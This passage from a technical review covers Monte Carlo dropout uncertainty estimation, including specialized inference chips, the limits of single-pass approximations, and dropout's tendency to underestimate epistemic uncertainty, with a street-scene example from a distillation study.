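Specialized chips still run the repeated passes, but each pass takes less time or energy. *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) describes a programmable chip for dropout networks that compute with complex numbers. Compared with a graphics card, it completed three passes nearly 13 times faster for a small network and 4.5 times faster for a large one, and used over 90% less power. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (2026) presents a chip for aerial search and rescue with a built-in generator of Gaussian random numbers. This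 design suits networks with Gaussian weights better than dropout networks.

For a drone, the chips' lower power consumption may matter as much as their speed. The chips also avoid the independence assumption, because they run the passes instead of approximating their result.

### Errors that a perfect approximation would share

A perfect single-pass approximation would give the same result as infinitely many dropout passes. It would remove the random error of using five or 50 passes, but dropout would still tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) warns that dropout's uncertainty estimates may be too low, particularly far from the training data. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the estimates also depend on the dropout rate and the network's design.

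When all the dropout passes confidently agree on a wrong label, an approximation that closely matches them will also give almost no uncertainty. The bound that Foong and colleagues proved for networks with one hidden layer holds no matter how the variance is computed.

One street scene in the study by Shen and colleagues shows part of the camera car at the bottom of the image. The dropout teacher labelled it as road with high confidence, while the student gave it a high uncertainty. That uncertainty was appropriate, but it arose only because the student did not reproduce its teacher's output exactly.
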